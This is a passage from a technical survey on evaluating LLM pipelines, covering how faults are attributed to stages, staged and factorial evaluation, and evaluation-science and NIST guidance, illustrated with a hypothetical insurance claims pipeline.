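A low stage score isn't a diagnosis by itself, since the stage's faults may be harmless. When developers ask which stage is responsible for bad results, they could be asking any of three questions:

- Which stage was faulty?
- Which fault changed the result?
- Which stage most affects quality on average?

The answers can all differ. The table gives invented results for 1,000 runs of the claims pipeline.

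| Stage | Runs in which it was faulty | Runs that correcting the fault would save | Runs that the best available upgrade would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Retrieve the policy | 40 | 35 | 10 |
| Decide | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Write the letter | 15 | 15 | 5 |

The extraction stage is faulty most often, but most of its faults are slightly wrong dates, which rarely affect the payment. The search stage does the most damage, but the insurer would gain most from a stronger decision model. This model avoids 15 of the decision stage's own 20 faults and, if it also receives the policy schedule, detects the wrong wording in 25 other claims. The best alternative search engine prevents only 10 failures.

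Yoon and Kim found a similar mismatch in their customer service pipeline. The router contributed most to failures, but adding examples to the rewriting stage worked better.

### Faulty stages in 1,500 runs

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, developed a tool for finding faulty stages. It works on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipelines, which look up passages and write an answer from them. The tool, RAGLog, doesn't need to know the right answer or even whether the run failed. It works as follows:

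1. A proxy records every call that the pipeline makes to an outside service, so the developers don't have to change their code.
2. Fixed rules assign each call to a stage, using clues such as the web address and the model name. A language model handles calls that the rules don't recognise.
3. The tool copies the contents of the calls into a common schema with five stages. A rewriter rephrases the question, an embedder turns it into a list of numbers, a retriever finds passages, a reranker selects the best ones and a generator writes the answer. Some pipelines have no rewriter or reranker.
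4. Several checks examine each stage. Rules look for problems such as a date missing from the rewritten question, embeddings measure how similar the question is to the passages, and a small language model handles checks that require understanding the text.
5. For each stage, a statistical classifier combines the measurements from the whole run into a probability that the stage was faulty.

In one check, the language model lists the pieces of information that the question requires and looks for each one at every stage of the pipeline. The likely source of the error is the retriever if no retrieved passage contains a required piece, the reranker if only the passages it dropped contain the piece, and the generator if it received the piece but left it out. Of the five language-model checks, this was the only one whose removal significantly lowered accuracy on both of the study's test sets.

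Naveed and colleagues tested RAGLog on five open-source pipelines, each answering the same 300 questions. To label the faulty stages, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined every run together with the reference answer and its evidence, which RAGLog never received. Claude Opus 5.5 settled the 367 runs on which they disagreed. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
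|---|---|---|
| No faulty stage | 941 | 8 |
| At least one faulty stage | 202 | 349 |

Of the 1,500 runs, 551 (37%) had a faulty stage, and 202 of those (also 37%) still produced the right answer. We can use these runs to estimate the two unknowns in the earlier formula for a run's success. The chance that a run without faults succeeds, *a*, was 99% (941 of 949), and the chance that a run with a fault still succeeds, *b*, was 37%.

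Both estimates depend on the judges. Because the judges saw the reference answer, they may have looked harder for a fault when the answer was wrong, which would raise *a* and lower *b*. They may also have been too strict. In the separate development runs, the researchers reviewed 64 right answers that the judges had marked as faulty only because of unsupported statements, and corrected 19 of the labels, or 2% of all development runs. The researchers didn't check the test labels by hand. A similar error rate there would remove about 30 of the 202 runs that had right answers but were marked as faulty.

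Of the 357 wrong answers, 252 (71%) came from runs with a fault before the generator. The judges found 341 faults in those earlier stages, so at most 341 runs had one, and at most 89 of the 1,143 right answers (8%) came from such runs. The association is strong. Naveed and colleagues sometimes describe these faults as the cause of the wrong answers, but the labels show only that the faults occurred.

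Naveed and colleagues also injected faults into single stages, using questions that the pipeline had previously answered without a fault. The judges then checked whether the targeted stage had become faulty.

| Stage | Injections | Confirmed faults | Wrong answers after a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 60 | 60 | 17 (28%) |
| Embedder | 150 | 150 | 19 (13%) |
| Retriever | 60 | 50 | 49 (98%) |
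| Reranker | 60 | 29 | 26 (90%) |
| Generator | 150 | 33 | 17 (52%) |

The pipelines usually recovered from a misspelled name or a query cut in half, but almost never from missing evidence. Of the confirmed faults, 60% still ended in a right answer, compared with 37% of the naturally faulty runs, so *b* depends heavily on the mix of faults. The table also makes injections look more effective than they were, because Naveed and colleagues selected its 480 runs from a set of 634 and gave priority to confirmed faults. In the full set, only 54% of injections produced a fault at the targeted stage.

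To measure how well RAGLog finds faulty stages, they compared it with two coding agents that received the same logs and the same definitions of a fault. *Precision* is the share of flagged stages that are faulty, *recall* is the share of faulty stages that the tool flags, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Tool | Precision, natural faults | Recall, natural faults | F1, natural faults | F1, injected faults |
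|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLog with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The coding agents raised fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the natural faults. They did especially badly on the 202 faulty runs where the final answer was right. In these, RAGLog correctly identified at least one faulty stage 71% of the time, Claude Code 29% and Codex 16%. But RAGLog also flagged 13.6% of fault-free runs, so a team monitoring thousands of runs a day would have many false alarms to inspect.

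The gap was much smaller on injected faults, perhaps because a wrong year or half a query stands out in a log. A test with injected faults alone would have made the three tools look almost equally good. Part of RAGLog's lead on natural faults may come from training. Its classifiers learned from 1,000 runs labeled by the same judges, while the coding agents saw no examples. On pipelines that Naveed and colleagues left out of the training data, RAGLog's F1 on natural faults fell to 0.67, which was still higher than either agent's.

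### Scoring a stage only where earlier stages succeeded

*Staged evaluation* is a simpler way to avoid attributing earlier mistakes to a later stage. It scores a stage only on runs where the earlier stages succeeded. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes such a test for a business assistant that sends each query to one or more specialised agents. The evaluators first check whether each query went to the right agents, then measure retrieval and answer quality only for the queries that did.

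If "success" at each stage means that the output had no fault, the staged scores are the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on in the earlier formula, and their product is the exact share of runs without faults.

The drawback is that each stage's score depends on which queries reach it. Microsoft says routing accuracy rose from the 70% range to the high 80s during the project. The queries that the router had previously got wrong may also be harder for the later stages, and they now enter the retrieval test. With invented numbers, the effect could look like this:

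| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly routed queries, out of 1,000 | 700 | 880 |
| Retrieval also right | 630 | 738 |
| Retrieval score | 90% | 84% |

The retriever is the same in both columns. It still finds the right documents for 630 of the original 700 queries, but for only 108 of the 180 new ones, so its score drops from 90% to 84%. A team that looked only at this score would look for a problem that doesn't exist and miss that 108 more queries now get the right documents.

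An evaluator can avoid this by comparing retrieval only on the queries that both versions of the router handled correctly, or by supplying the correct routing for every query and scoring the retriever on all 1,000. Like any test on clean inputs, though, this doesn't show how well a stage performs on faulty ones.

### Replacing an output and rerunning

To find out which fault changed a result, an evaluator can keep the run as it was up to a chosen stage, replace that stage's output with a correct one, and rerun everything after it. If the result is now right, the stage's original output probably caused the error.

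One successful rerun isn't enough, because the later stages might have succeeded by chance. The evaluator should also rerun them several times with the original output:

effect of the fault = success rate with the corrected output − success rate with the original output

Suppose the decision stage reaches the right payment in 9 of 10 reruns with the 2026 policy wording and in 1 of 10 with the 2025 wording. The effect of the wording is then 80 percentage points. If both rates were 90%, the wording wouldn't be the problem, and the original failure would have been due to chance.

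*CausalFlow* (2026) describes an automated version for agents, which found a working repair for 42.7% of failed runs. The remaining failures may have had more than one cause, or the replacements the method tried may have been wrong.

Rerunning part of a system can take a lot of preparation. *DoVer* (2025), which tests explanations of failures in teams of agents by intervening in the run, reports that adding the necessary checkpoints to existing systems took considerable engineering work. Adding them should be easier in a pipeline with fixed stages and complete traces. The insurer would also have to make sure the reruns can't send real letters or payment orders.

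The "correct" output for a stage is less obvious. When the decision stage receives the 2025 wording, the right output for its input is €1,300, but the policyholder should get €1,600. Replacing €1,300 with €1,600 would make the run succeed even though the decision stage processed its input correctly. To avoid attributing the failure to such a stage, *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that can be replaced to make the run succeed. It treats later steps that also meet this condition as consequences of the root cause.

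This works if there is only one cause. But suppose the extraction stage reads the €1,800 invoice as €1,000, and the search also returns the 2025 wording, which has an excess of €500 instead of €200.

| Corrected stage | Payment |
|---|---|
| None | €1,000 − €500 = €500 |
| Extraction only | €1,800 − €500 = €1,300 |
| Search only | €1,000 − €200 = €800 |
| Both | €1,800 − €200 = €1,600 |

Correcting either fault alone leaves the payment wrong. A search for the earliest single correction would therefore identify the decision stage, the only one of the three that worked properly, as the source of the error, because replacing its output with €1,600 corrects the payment.

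The opposite problem occurs when two faults cause harm only together. If the extraction stage misreads the year of the loss and a later check misses the mistake, correcting either fault would fix the result. The rule then attributes the failure entirely to the extraction stage, even though the faulty check may miss many other mistakes.

An evaluator can find joint causes by correcting two outputs at a time. Four stages give six pairs to test, but a 50-step agent run gives 1,225. Some researchers instead let human annotators name several root causes per run, as in *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of failures in automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems). Its two annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 while calibrating the categories. A failure may also have no responsible step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100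 failed runs and found 12 in which the agent hadn't caused the failure.

### Finding the decisive error from the trace

Reruns are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead ask a language model to read the trace and name the decisive error. The best-known early test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents based on GPT-4o. Human annotators marked the decisive step in each run. AgenTracer, also from 2025, was an early attempt to train a model for the job. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its developers trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data came from replaying runs with changes and from injecting faults.

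Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to map which steps relied on which earlier outputs. The model then lists suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and what they affected. Finally, it picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have prevented the failure, using only the trace and no rerun.

In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It answered five instead of six. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

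The table shows how often three approaches found the exact step when all three used the model GLM-5.2. Deng and colleagues used 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark.

| Benchmark | Reading the whole trace at once | Best competing method | DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 17.9% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | 69.7% | 72.0% | 80.3% |

The 80.3% is probably a poor guide to DeFA's accuracy on ordinary failures. *Who&When Pro* creates each failed run by replaying the beginning of a successful one and injecting a single failure. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only injections that turn success into failure, so every failed run has a single known cause. Even the simplest method's score rises from 18% to 70% on this benchmark, so most of the difference between DeFA's two scores comes from the change of benchmark.

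Who&When has weaknesses too. It has only 184 runs, so the 95% interval around DeFA's score is about 45% to 60%. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the benchmark covers a limited range of agents and tasks, and that its decisive errors tend to come early. A method that favours early steps could do well on it but badly on runs where the errors come later. Critical errors often occurred in the middle or towards the end of the 486 failed runs that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined.

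Human annotators can usually agree on one decisive error when asked to pick one. In *TRAJDEBUG*, at least two of three annotators chose the same error in 98.2% of customer service runs and in 91.9% of coding runs, which were about four times as long. Their agreement doesn't rule out other causes that the labels omit. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which has 1,140 labelled failures, emphasizes the difference between introducing an error and inheriting one from an earlier instruction. By that distinction, a decision stage that correctly applies the wrong policy wording would not have introduced the error.

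A diagnosis is most useful if it leads to a repair. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's findings to a system that writes instructions for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with that system's own method. Manglik and colleagues look for patterns across many runs, which may be more useful than explaining a failure that never recurs. In their system, some agents read a small sample of traces and propose explanations, and others test each explanation against the whole collection. In one such test, an agent had used Python for 112 of the wrong answers, and in 94 of those the code ran without an error message but solved the wrong mathematical problem.

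Human experts given the system's reports improved an agent's success rate by 30.4 points, compared with 16.2 points for reports from the strongest alternative. Because the experts fixed the agent themselves, this test measures the reports' value more directly than agreement with a label does.

### Which component matters most on average

A team choosing what to improve next also needs to know how much each component affects quality over many runs. The edge sensitivities described earlier measure how far changes travel, but not whether they improve the results. Lukassen and colleagues address this with a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of the available options.

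The experiment combined the three retrieval methods and three models with a dummy component called "finalize", which was either on or off and never changed the answer. This made 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Running each on 50 questions gave 900 answers, which a judge graded as wrong (0), partly right (1) or right (2). One grade was unreadable.

To separate the effects of the components from the difficulty of the questions, CAFE normally uses a *mixed model*. In its simplest form,

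grade = effect of the configuration + effect of the question + chance

The effect of the configuration includes a term for each component and one for each pair of components. CAFE then ranks the components by partial η²:

partial η² = variation due to the component / (variation due to the component + unexplained variation)

| Component | Partial η² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.228 | below 0.001 |
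| Model | 0.052 | below 0.001 |
| Retrieval and model in combination | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Dummy | 0.000 | 0.68 |

The dummy is a useful check because an analysis that found an effect for it would be unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues also shuffled the grades at random 500 times, which removed any real effect. The analysis then reported significant effects 4.9% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance.

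The published test statistics imply that retrieval, the largest contributor among the components, accounted for about 22% of the variation in the grades, the model for 4% and the interaction between the two for 1%. The other 73% came from differences between questions and from chance.

The ranking also depends on the options in the test. The table shows the average grade for each combination, with the two settings of the dummy combined.

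| Retrieval | Gemma 3, 4B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Two closest passages | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Best two of twelve, chosen by a reranker | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.78 |

Much of retrieval's effect comes from the first row, where the models had to answer from memory. If a team would never use the pipeline without retrieval, only the other two rows matter. In those rows, adding the reranker raises the average grade by 0.22 and replacing the smallest model with the largest raises it by 0.25, so the choice of model matters about as much as the reranker.

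CAFE allows repeated runs, but the 900 answers came from 18 configurations and 50 questions, so each configuration answered each question only once. The dummy accidentally provides a repetition because it does nothing, so each of the nine real configurations answered every question twice. The average grades from the two rounds differed by as much as 0.08, purely by chance. The best configuration scored 1.78 and a version with the medium-sized model scored 1.76. That gap is smaller than 0.08, so the experiment can't show which is better.

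The simple mixed model couldn't estimate the effect of the questions, so it became an ordinary analysis of variance without that effect. The software also gives a warning that the p-values may be unstable. A second model, which treats the grades as ordered categories and includes an effect for each question, supports the main conclusions about retrieval and its combination with the language model. But neither statistical model lets the benefit of retrieval vary from question to question, so both may understate the uncertainty about new questions.

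The insurer could run a similar experiment with three extraction prompts, two search engines and three decision models. Testing all 18 combinations once on 200 claims would take 3,600 runs, or €360 at €0.10 per run. Each additional component multiplies the number of combinations, and five components with three options each would require 243. A *fractional* factorial design tests only a subset of the combinations, so it provides less information about how the components interact. Lukassen and colleagues plan to add fractional designs to CAFE.

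## What evaluation science recommends

An evaluator can score runs, repeat them and trace failures to a stage without deciding what the results should mean to the people who rely on them. *Evaluation science* is the study of how to measure what AI systems do and how they affect people, with the aim of giving such decisions a better basis. Little of this literature is about pipelines, so applying its advice to them usually takes extra reasoning.

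In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe a science of evaluation in which researchers would derive testable hypotheses from theories about a system. They would also keep refining their instruments, which would give consistent results that hold outside the test. But in current practice, researchers often quickly build fixed sets of test questions that they expect to be obsolete within months.

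The claims pipeline's 85% pass rate doesn't explain when or why the pipeline fails. The insurer can test a hypothesis, such as that the pipeline picks the wrong policy year more often in the weeks after a renewal, and use it to predict errors on claims that aren't in the test set.

### Lessons from medicine, cars and aircraft

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from older fields: metrics should track real-world performance, evaluators should refine them over time, and evaluation needs institutions to support it.

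On real-world performance, they point out that drug developers test in stages before and during clinical trials, and that aircraft makers start with simulations. Testing also continues after release. A US database of reported side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. By contrast, they cite a finding that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI systems up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

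The paper recommends assessing AI systems in the context where people use them. It doesn't specify how to score a run, how to combine stage scores or how many times to repeat a run. We can infer fairly directly from this advice that an insurer should test its whole pipeline rather than only the model inside it. The inference that the test should include the employee who approves large payments is less direct, but that employee is also part of the context.

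The advice on monitoring needs some adaptation because patients and doctors often notice a serious side effect, but a policyholder may not notice an underpayment. Suppose the pipeline underpays 3% of 100,000 claims a year. If one in twenty of the 3,000 underpaid policyholders complains, the insurer gets 150 complaints and may think the error rate is 0.15%. Experts who review a random sample of 500 claims would find about 15 underpayments, giving an estimate of 3% with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 4.5%.

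Car safety is an example of refining a metric. The industry at first blamed drivers for accidents, then began to measure how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. In Europe, these measurements later included the protection of pedestrians and cyclists. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that writes working programs that its users often misunderstand. Its developers could test whether the code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

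An insurer might likewise learn that policyholders phone because they can't understand its letters, even when the letters are correct, and add a check for clarity. The new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones, but if the insurer has kept its traces, it can rescore the old runs with the new check.

The case for institutions starts with two examples, the US Food and Drug Administration and the agency that tests cars. Weidinger and colleagues cite the car agency's estimate that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. The estimate supports car safety work as a whole but doesn't isolate the contribution of testing. The lesson about institutions is also the hardest to apply to LLM pipelines, because an agency can test a car that a million people will drive, while the claims pipeline may exist at only one insurer. Shared tools and standard reporting forms seem more useful for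 such systems than a central test laboratory.

### From a broad concept to a measurement

Before the insurer can measure whether "the claim was handled properly", it has to decide what that means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that social scientists have long dealt with this problem, because they also measure abstract and contested concepts, such as democracy. They adapt Adcock and Collier's four-level framework, which the table applies to the claims pipeline.

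| Level | "The claim was handled properly" |
|---|---|
| **Background concept:** everything people might mean by the term | Right payment, clear letter, quick decision, polite tone, equal treatment of similar claims, human oversight |
| **Systematized concept:** an explicit definition | The payment matches the policy in force on the date of loss, the letter gives the right amount and reason, and a human approved any payment above €1,500. The claim must meet every condition that applies. |
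| **Measurement instruments:** the procedures that produce the scores | A program compares the payment with an expert's figure, a judge reads the letter using written guidelines, and another program looks for the approval. The run fails if any check fails. |
| **Measurements:** the results | With the 2025 policy wording, the pipeline paid €1,300. Payment wrong, reason wrong, approval not required: not handled properly. |

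Defining the background concept means leaving parts of it out. The definition in the table ignores speed, so a correct payment made after six weeks would pass. A consumer group could object to that without knowing anything about language models. Wallach and colleagues see this as a major advantage of writing the definition down. If it exists only in the scoring code, few people outside the technical team can argue with it.

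Other objections concern the instruments used to apply the definition. If the judge passes letters that quote the wrong excess, for example, the definition is fine and the judge needs fixing. A team that separates these objections from objections to the definition avoids rewriting the definition when the judge is at fault, or tuning a judge that measures the wrong thing.

Aggregation rules belong to both levels, because the definition sets how the parts combine and the scoring software applies that rule. Choosing between a weighted mean and a requirement that every check pass is therefore part of defining proper handling, not just a technical decision.

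Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether a measurement is valid. Four of them would be especially useful to the insurer:

- **Content validity:** do the conditions cover the important parts of proper handling?
- **Convergent validity:** do the scores agree with those of experienced claims handlers?
- **Predictive validity:** do claims that pass lead to fewer justified complaints?
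- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people act on the score? Developers might, for instance, raise it by referring every difficult claim to a human.

The answers apply only to a particular use, so a measure that works for household claims needs new checks before the insurer uses it for car accidents. The paper supports its framework with argument and worked examples, but doesn't compare teams that used it with teams that didn't.

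### Testing a system from the outside

The framework can apply to a whole pipeline or to one stage. In an early discussion of this choice, Barocas and colleagues (2021) weigh finding harm against finding its causes. They note that access may determine the choice. Outside evaluators can often see only a system's inputs and outputs.

Evaluators can sometimes still work out which component is responsible for a failure. In a study of commercial speech recognition that Barocas and colleagues describe, the systems made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers saying the same sequence of words. Because the words were identical, the researchers could be fairly sure that the cause was the acoustic model rather than the language model.

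An insurer that buys a closed claims pipeline could adapt this design by submitting the same claim in typed and handwritten form. If the payments differ consistently across many such pairs, the problem probably starts in the extraction stage. Barocas and colleagues wrote about performance differences between groups of people, so using their advice to study errors in general extends it.

### Deciding what matters in one workplace

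Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe *context specification*, which turns the concerns of the people who will work with a system into things an evaluator can measure. A team interviews people, studies documents and maps the existing workflow, then writes a "Context Brief". For each concern, the brief names a construct (the property to measure) and possible indicators of it. It also lists separately what the team can learn from the system's outputs and what it can only observe in real use.

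One example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants to use AI to rank job applicants. Staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, a question that becomes the construct "productivity". The brief also describes how the system could affect people. For example, a ranking influences a busy recruiter both through its scores and through which applications the recruiter sees first.

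In the claims pipeline, an employee who sees a proposed payment of €1,300 may approve it faster than one who calculates the amount from scratch. A test of the pipeline alone would not show this. The insurer could measure it by taking claims with a known error and giving some employees the proposal and others only the documents.

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process with this one example and report no evaluation of its results. The process would also take staff time, so a one-page version may be enough for a small internal tool.

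### Good outputs and useful systems

A correct output can still be of little use. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue this from what they count as 28 cases in which systems did well on a standard measure and badly in practice. They sort the failures into three groups:

- An easy measurement replaces the property that matters. About 40% of the programs that a coding assistant produced in one study contained security weaknesses, which tests of whether the code works would not reveal.
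- A short-term result stands in for a lasting one. Students may complete more assignments with AI and learn less.
- An average conceals a group for whom the system works badly.

They define *utility* as the change in what a person can do because of the system:

U = C(after) − C(before)

*C* is a list of measurements, such as speed, accuracy and skill, rather than one number. Suppose a claims handler settles 15 claims a day at 96% accuracy without the pipeline, and 40 a day at 94% accuracy with it. The utility is +25 claims a day and −2 percentage points of accuracy. A year later, the handler might be only 90% accurate without the pipeline, a loss of skill that the pipeline's own scores wouldn't show.

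A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the system's effect from the effects of other changes, such as new staff or easier claims. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore recommend comparing people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together.

The paper's cases were chosen as examples of good scores with poor outcomes, so they show that this happens but not how often. The paper also gives the number of cases variously as 28, 25 and 24. Several cases are older than generative AI, including a hospital system for detecting sepsis that missed 67% of cases despite good results in its developer's tests. The main worked example, a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers, is hypothetical, and so are its utility scores.

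They respond to the objection that such studies cost too much by arguing that a harmful deployment can cost far more. They also propose using simulated users to estimate long-term effects in days, but concede that a simulator may have the same blind spots as the system it tests. They would first check the simulator against data from real use, which still requires running the expensive study.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) mainly propose comparing AI systems with people on tests of ten abilities, such as memory and reasoning. They also call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on important workflows before relying on it in a specific setting. In their view, ability tests can help explain failures, while end-to-end tests inform the decision to deploy.

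They would also test systems together with their built-in tools, since developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model by itself. They acknowledge the drawback that if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its searching. This hardly matters for the insurer, because a policyholder doesn't care whether the pipeline remembered the excess or looked it up.

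### Official guidance

Official guidance is more specific about procedure, but much of it covers models and standard tests rather than complete products. The two NIST documents and the international guidance below are the most relevant to the practical questions in earlier sections.

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models and agent systems. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cited the draft in July. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. NIST has also published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report on analysing results.

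| | NIST AI 800-2 | NIST AI 800-3 | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Draft, January 2026 | Published, February 2026 | Published, July 2026 |
| **Scaffolding** (the software around a model) | Covers agents and the design of their scaffolding | Demonstrates its methods on models answering questions | Leaves agents out of scope and refers readers to AI 800-2 and others |
| **Configuration** | Document the settings of the test | State the assumptions behind the analysis | Record the model version, provider, code version and all relevant settings |
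| **Repetition** | Choose the number of trials per item, weighing uncertainty against cost | More trials per item can make estimates more precise | Run several trials per item and document the number |
| **Uncertainty** | Consider variation between outputs and between test items | Say which kind of accuracy the interval describes | Report standard errors or intervals |

AI 800-3 distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, the expected score on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is the measure the insurer needs.

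The draft of AI 800-2 treats repeated runs mostly as a choice about cost. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make them a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time. The comment also warns that errors in a test's answer key can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors, nearly every agent's stated confidence matched its results better.

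The International Network's guidance covers how to use existing tests but not how to build one, which is a large gap for the insurer because no public test contains its policies. The Network's advice on keeping complete logs, including the judge's, and on checking judges against humans is easy to apply to pipelines. A pipeline evaluator would need to record the settings of every stage.

The network also recommends a practice from the UK AI Security Institute, which has published a protocol for bringing out a model's full abilities. Evaluators should try prompts and settings on different test items from those they use for the final score. The network suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but stresses that these shares are only a rule of thumb.

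The insurer might split 200 claims into sets of 5, 145 and 50, with the last set kept for the final test. At an 80% success rate, the final score would have a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. An insurer that makes only a few changes to its prompts would do better to tune on 50 claims and test on 145, which lowers the standard error to 3.3 points.

The EU's AI Act sets one group of duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and another for AI systems, where the duties depend on how the system is used. The EU published a code of practice for the models in July 2025. The code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. These would be sensible goals for a claims pipeline too, but the code doesn't normally apply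 to an insurer that builds on another company's model.

NIST has also begun to evaluate whole applications. In a pilot called ARIA, it tested seven applications from five organisations, using one set of scenarios about TV spoilers, meal planning and route finding. Each application went through model testing, attempts to provoke failures, and field testing. Evaluators combined annotated conversations and testers' questionnaires in "measurement trees", which build a broad score from many smaller ones. NIST was still working out how to carry uncertainty through the trees and how to weight their parts. An evaluator who combines checks on a pipeline run faces the same problems.

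NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment, which can cover agentic systems. It fits the insurer's needs better than a standard benchmark does, but NIST released it as a draft, open for comment until October 2026. Another NIST project is developing automated checks that test each step of an agentic workflow and record the results in an audit trail, which would produce something like a trace with stage scores.

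### The case for testing models alone

The most obvious advantage of model-level tests is that they require fewer evaluations. With 10 models and 1,000 pipelines, testing each model once takes 10 evaluations, while testing every model in every pipeline takes 10,000. Even model-level tests can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that one broad evaluation of 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

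Results from a common test are also easier to compare. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Unlike a pipeline's score on one insurer's private claims, the results are useful to many buyers and come from questions that developers can't tune their models to.

A model developer also can't foresee every pipeline, and it has to make the release decision before most customers have built anything with the model. If the model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, tests of finished products would come too late. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that benchmarks are valuable for tracking abilities and for quick development, but consider them insufficient for deployments with serious consequences.

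These are good reasons for developers to test models, but weak reasons for an insurer to skip testing its pipeline. The results that Gorinova and colleagues listed show that the same model can do far better in one agent program than in another, so a model's score leaves a lot of uncertainty about a product built on that model.

Cost is also less of an obstacle for one organisation with one pipeline. At €0.10 per run, trying a new model on 200 claims costs €20. Having experts prepare the correct answers is more expensive, taking 50 hours at 15 minutes per claim, but the insurer can reuse those answers for every model it tries. The insurer could reasonably use public model tests to choose a shortlist, then test the shortlisted models on its own claims to choose one.

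### Comparing the recommendations

The sources differ most in what they evaluate, from a single model to the people who use a finished system.

| Source | Unit evaluated | Evidence required | Reporting | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | System in its context of use | Performance under realistic conditions, from several methods | Shared tools and documentation templates | Yes, with findings used to improve earlier tests |
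| Wallach and colleagues | Any model or system | Several kinds of evidence that the measurement is valid | An explicit definition of the concept | Check validity again in each new context |
| Barocas and colleagues | Whole system, components or both | Separate results for groups of people | The evaluation's design choices and trade-offs | Evaluation possible before or after release |
| Holmes and colleagues | System within a workplace | Indicators tied to local concerns | Context Brief | Compare successive briefs |
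| Mondal and Bhardwaj | People affected by the system | Changes in what they can do, over time and by group | Separate utility results for each group | Yes, but not as a substitute for earlier tests |
| Burnell and colleagues | System with its built-in tools | Ability tests with human comparisons, plus tests of real workflows | Profile of abilities with uncertainty | None proposed |
| NIST, AI 800-2 draft | Model or agent on automated tests | Tests that suit a stated objective | Settings, results and qualified claims | Left to separate work |
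| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Model on automated tests | Suitable tests and graders checked against humans | Logs, versions, settings and uncertainty | None proposed |

Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote the first three papers, and several of her co-authors worked on two of them. The papers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

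NIST covers monitoring in a separate report, AI 800-4, published in March 2026. It draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review to describe current practices and difficulties. The report is useful evidence of what organisations struggle with, but it doesn't measure how many failures a given monitoring method would catch.

### Tested advice and advice by analogy

The advice to repeat runs has the strongest support. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs showed that scores can differ by several points even when nothing has changed, and Princeton's comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Direct evidence also supports recording the configuration and checking the scorer, since changes to either have moved published scores by tens of points. NIST tested its statistical methods on simulated data and on 22 models with three sets of questions, but not on pipelines.

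The evidence for whole-system testing is more mixed. Earlier sections described many cases in which stage scores or model scores failed to predict the result of a run. The ARIA pilot showed that an agency can test complete applications, including with people using them. But the pilot tested only seven applications, too few to establish how well such tests predict performance after release, or whether they predict it better than cheaper tests do.

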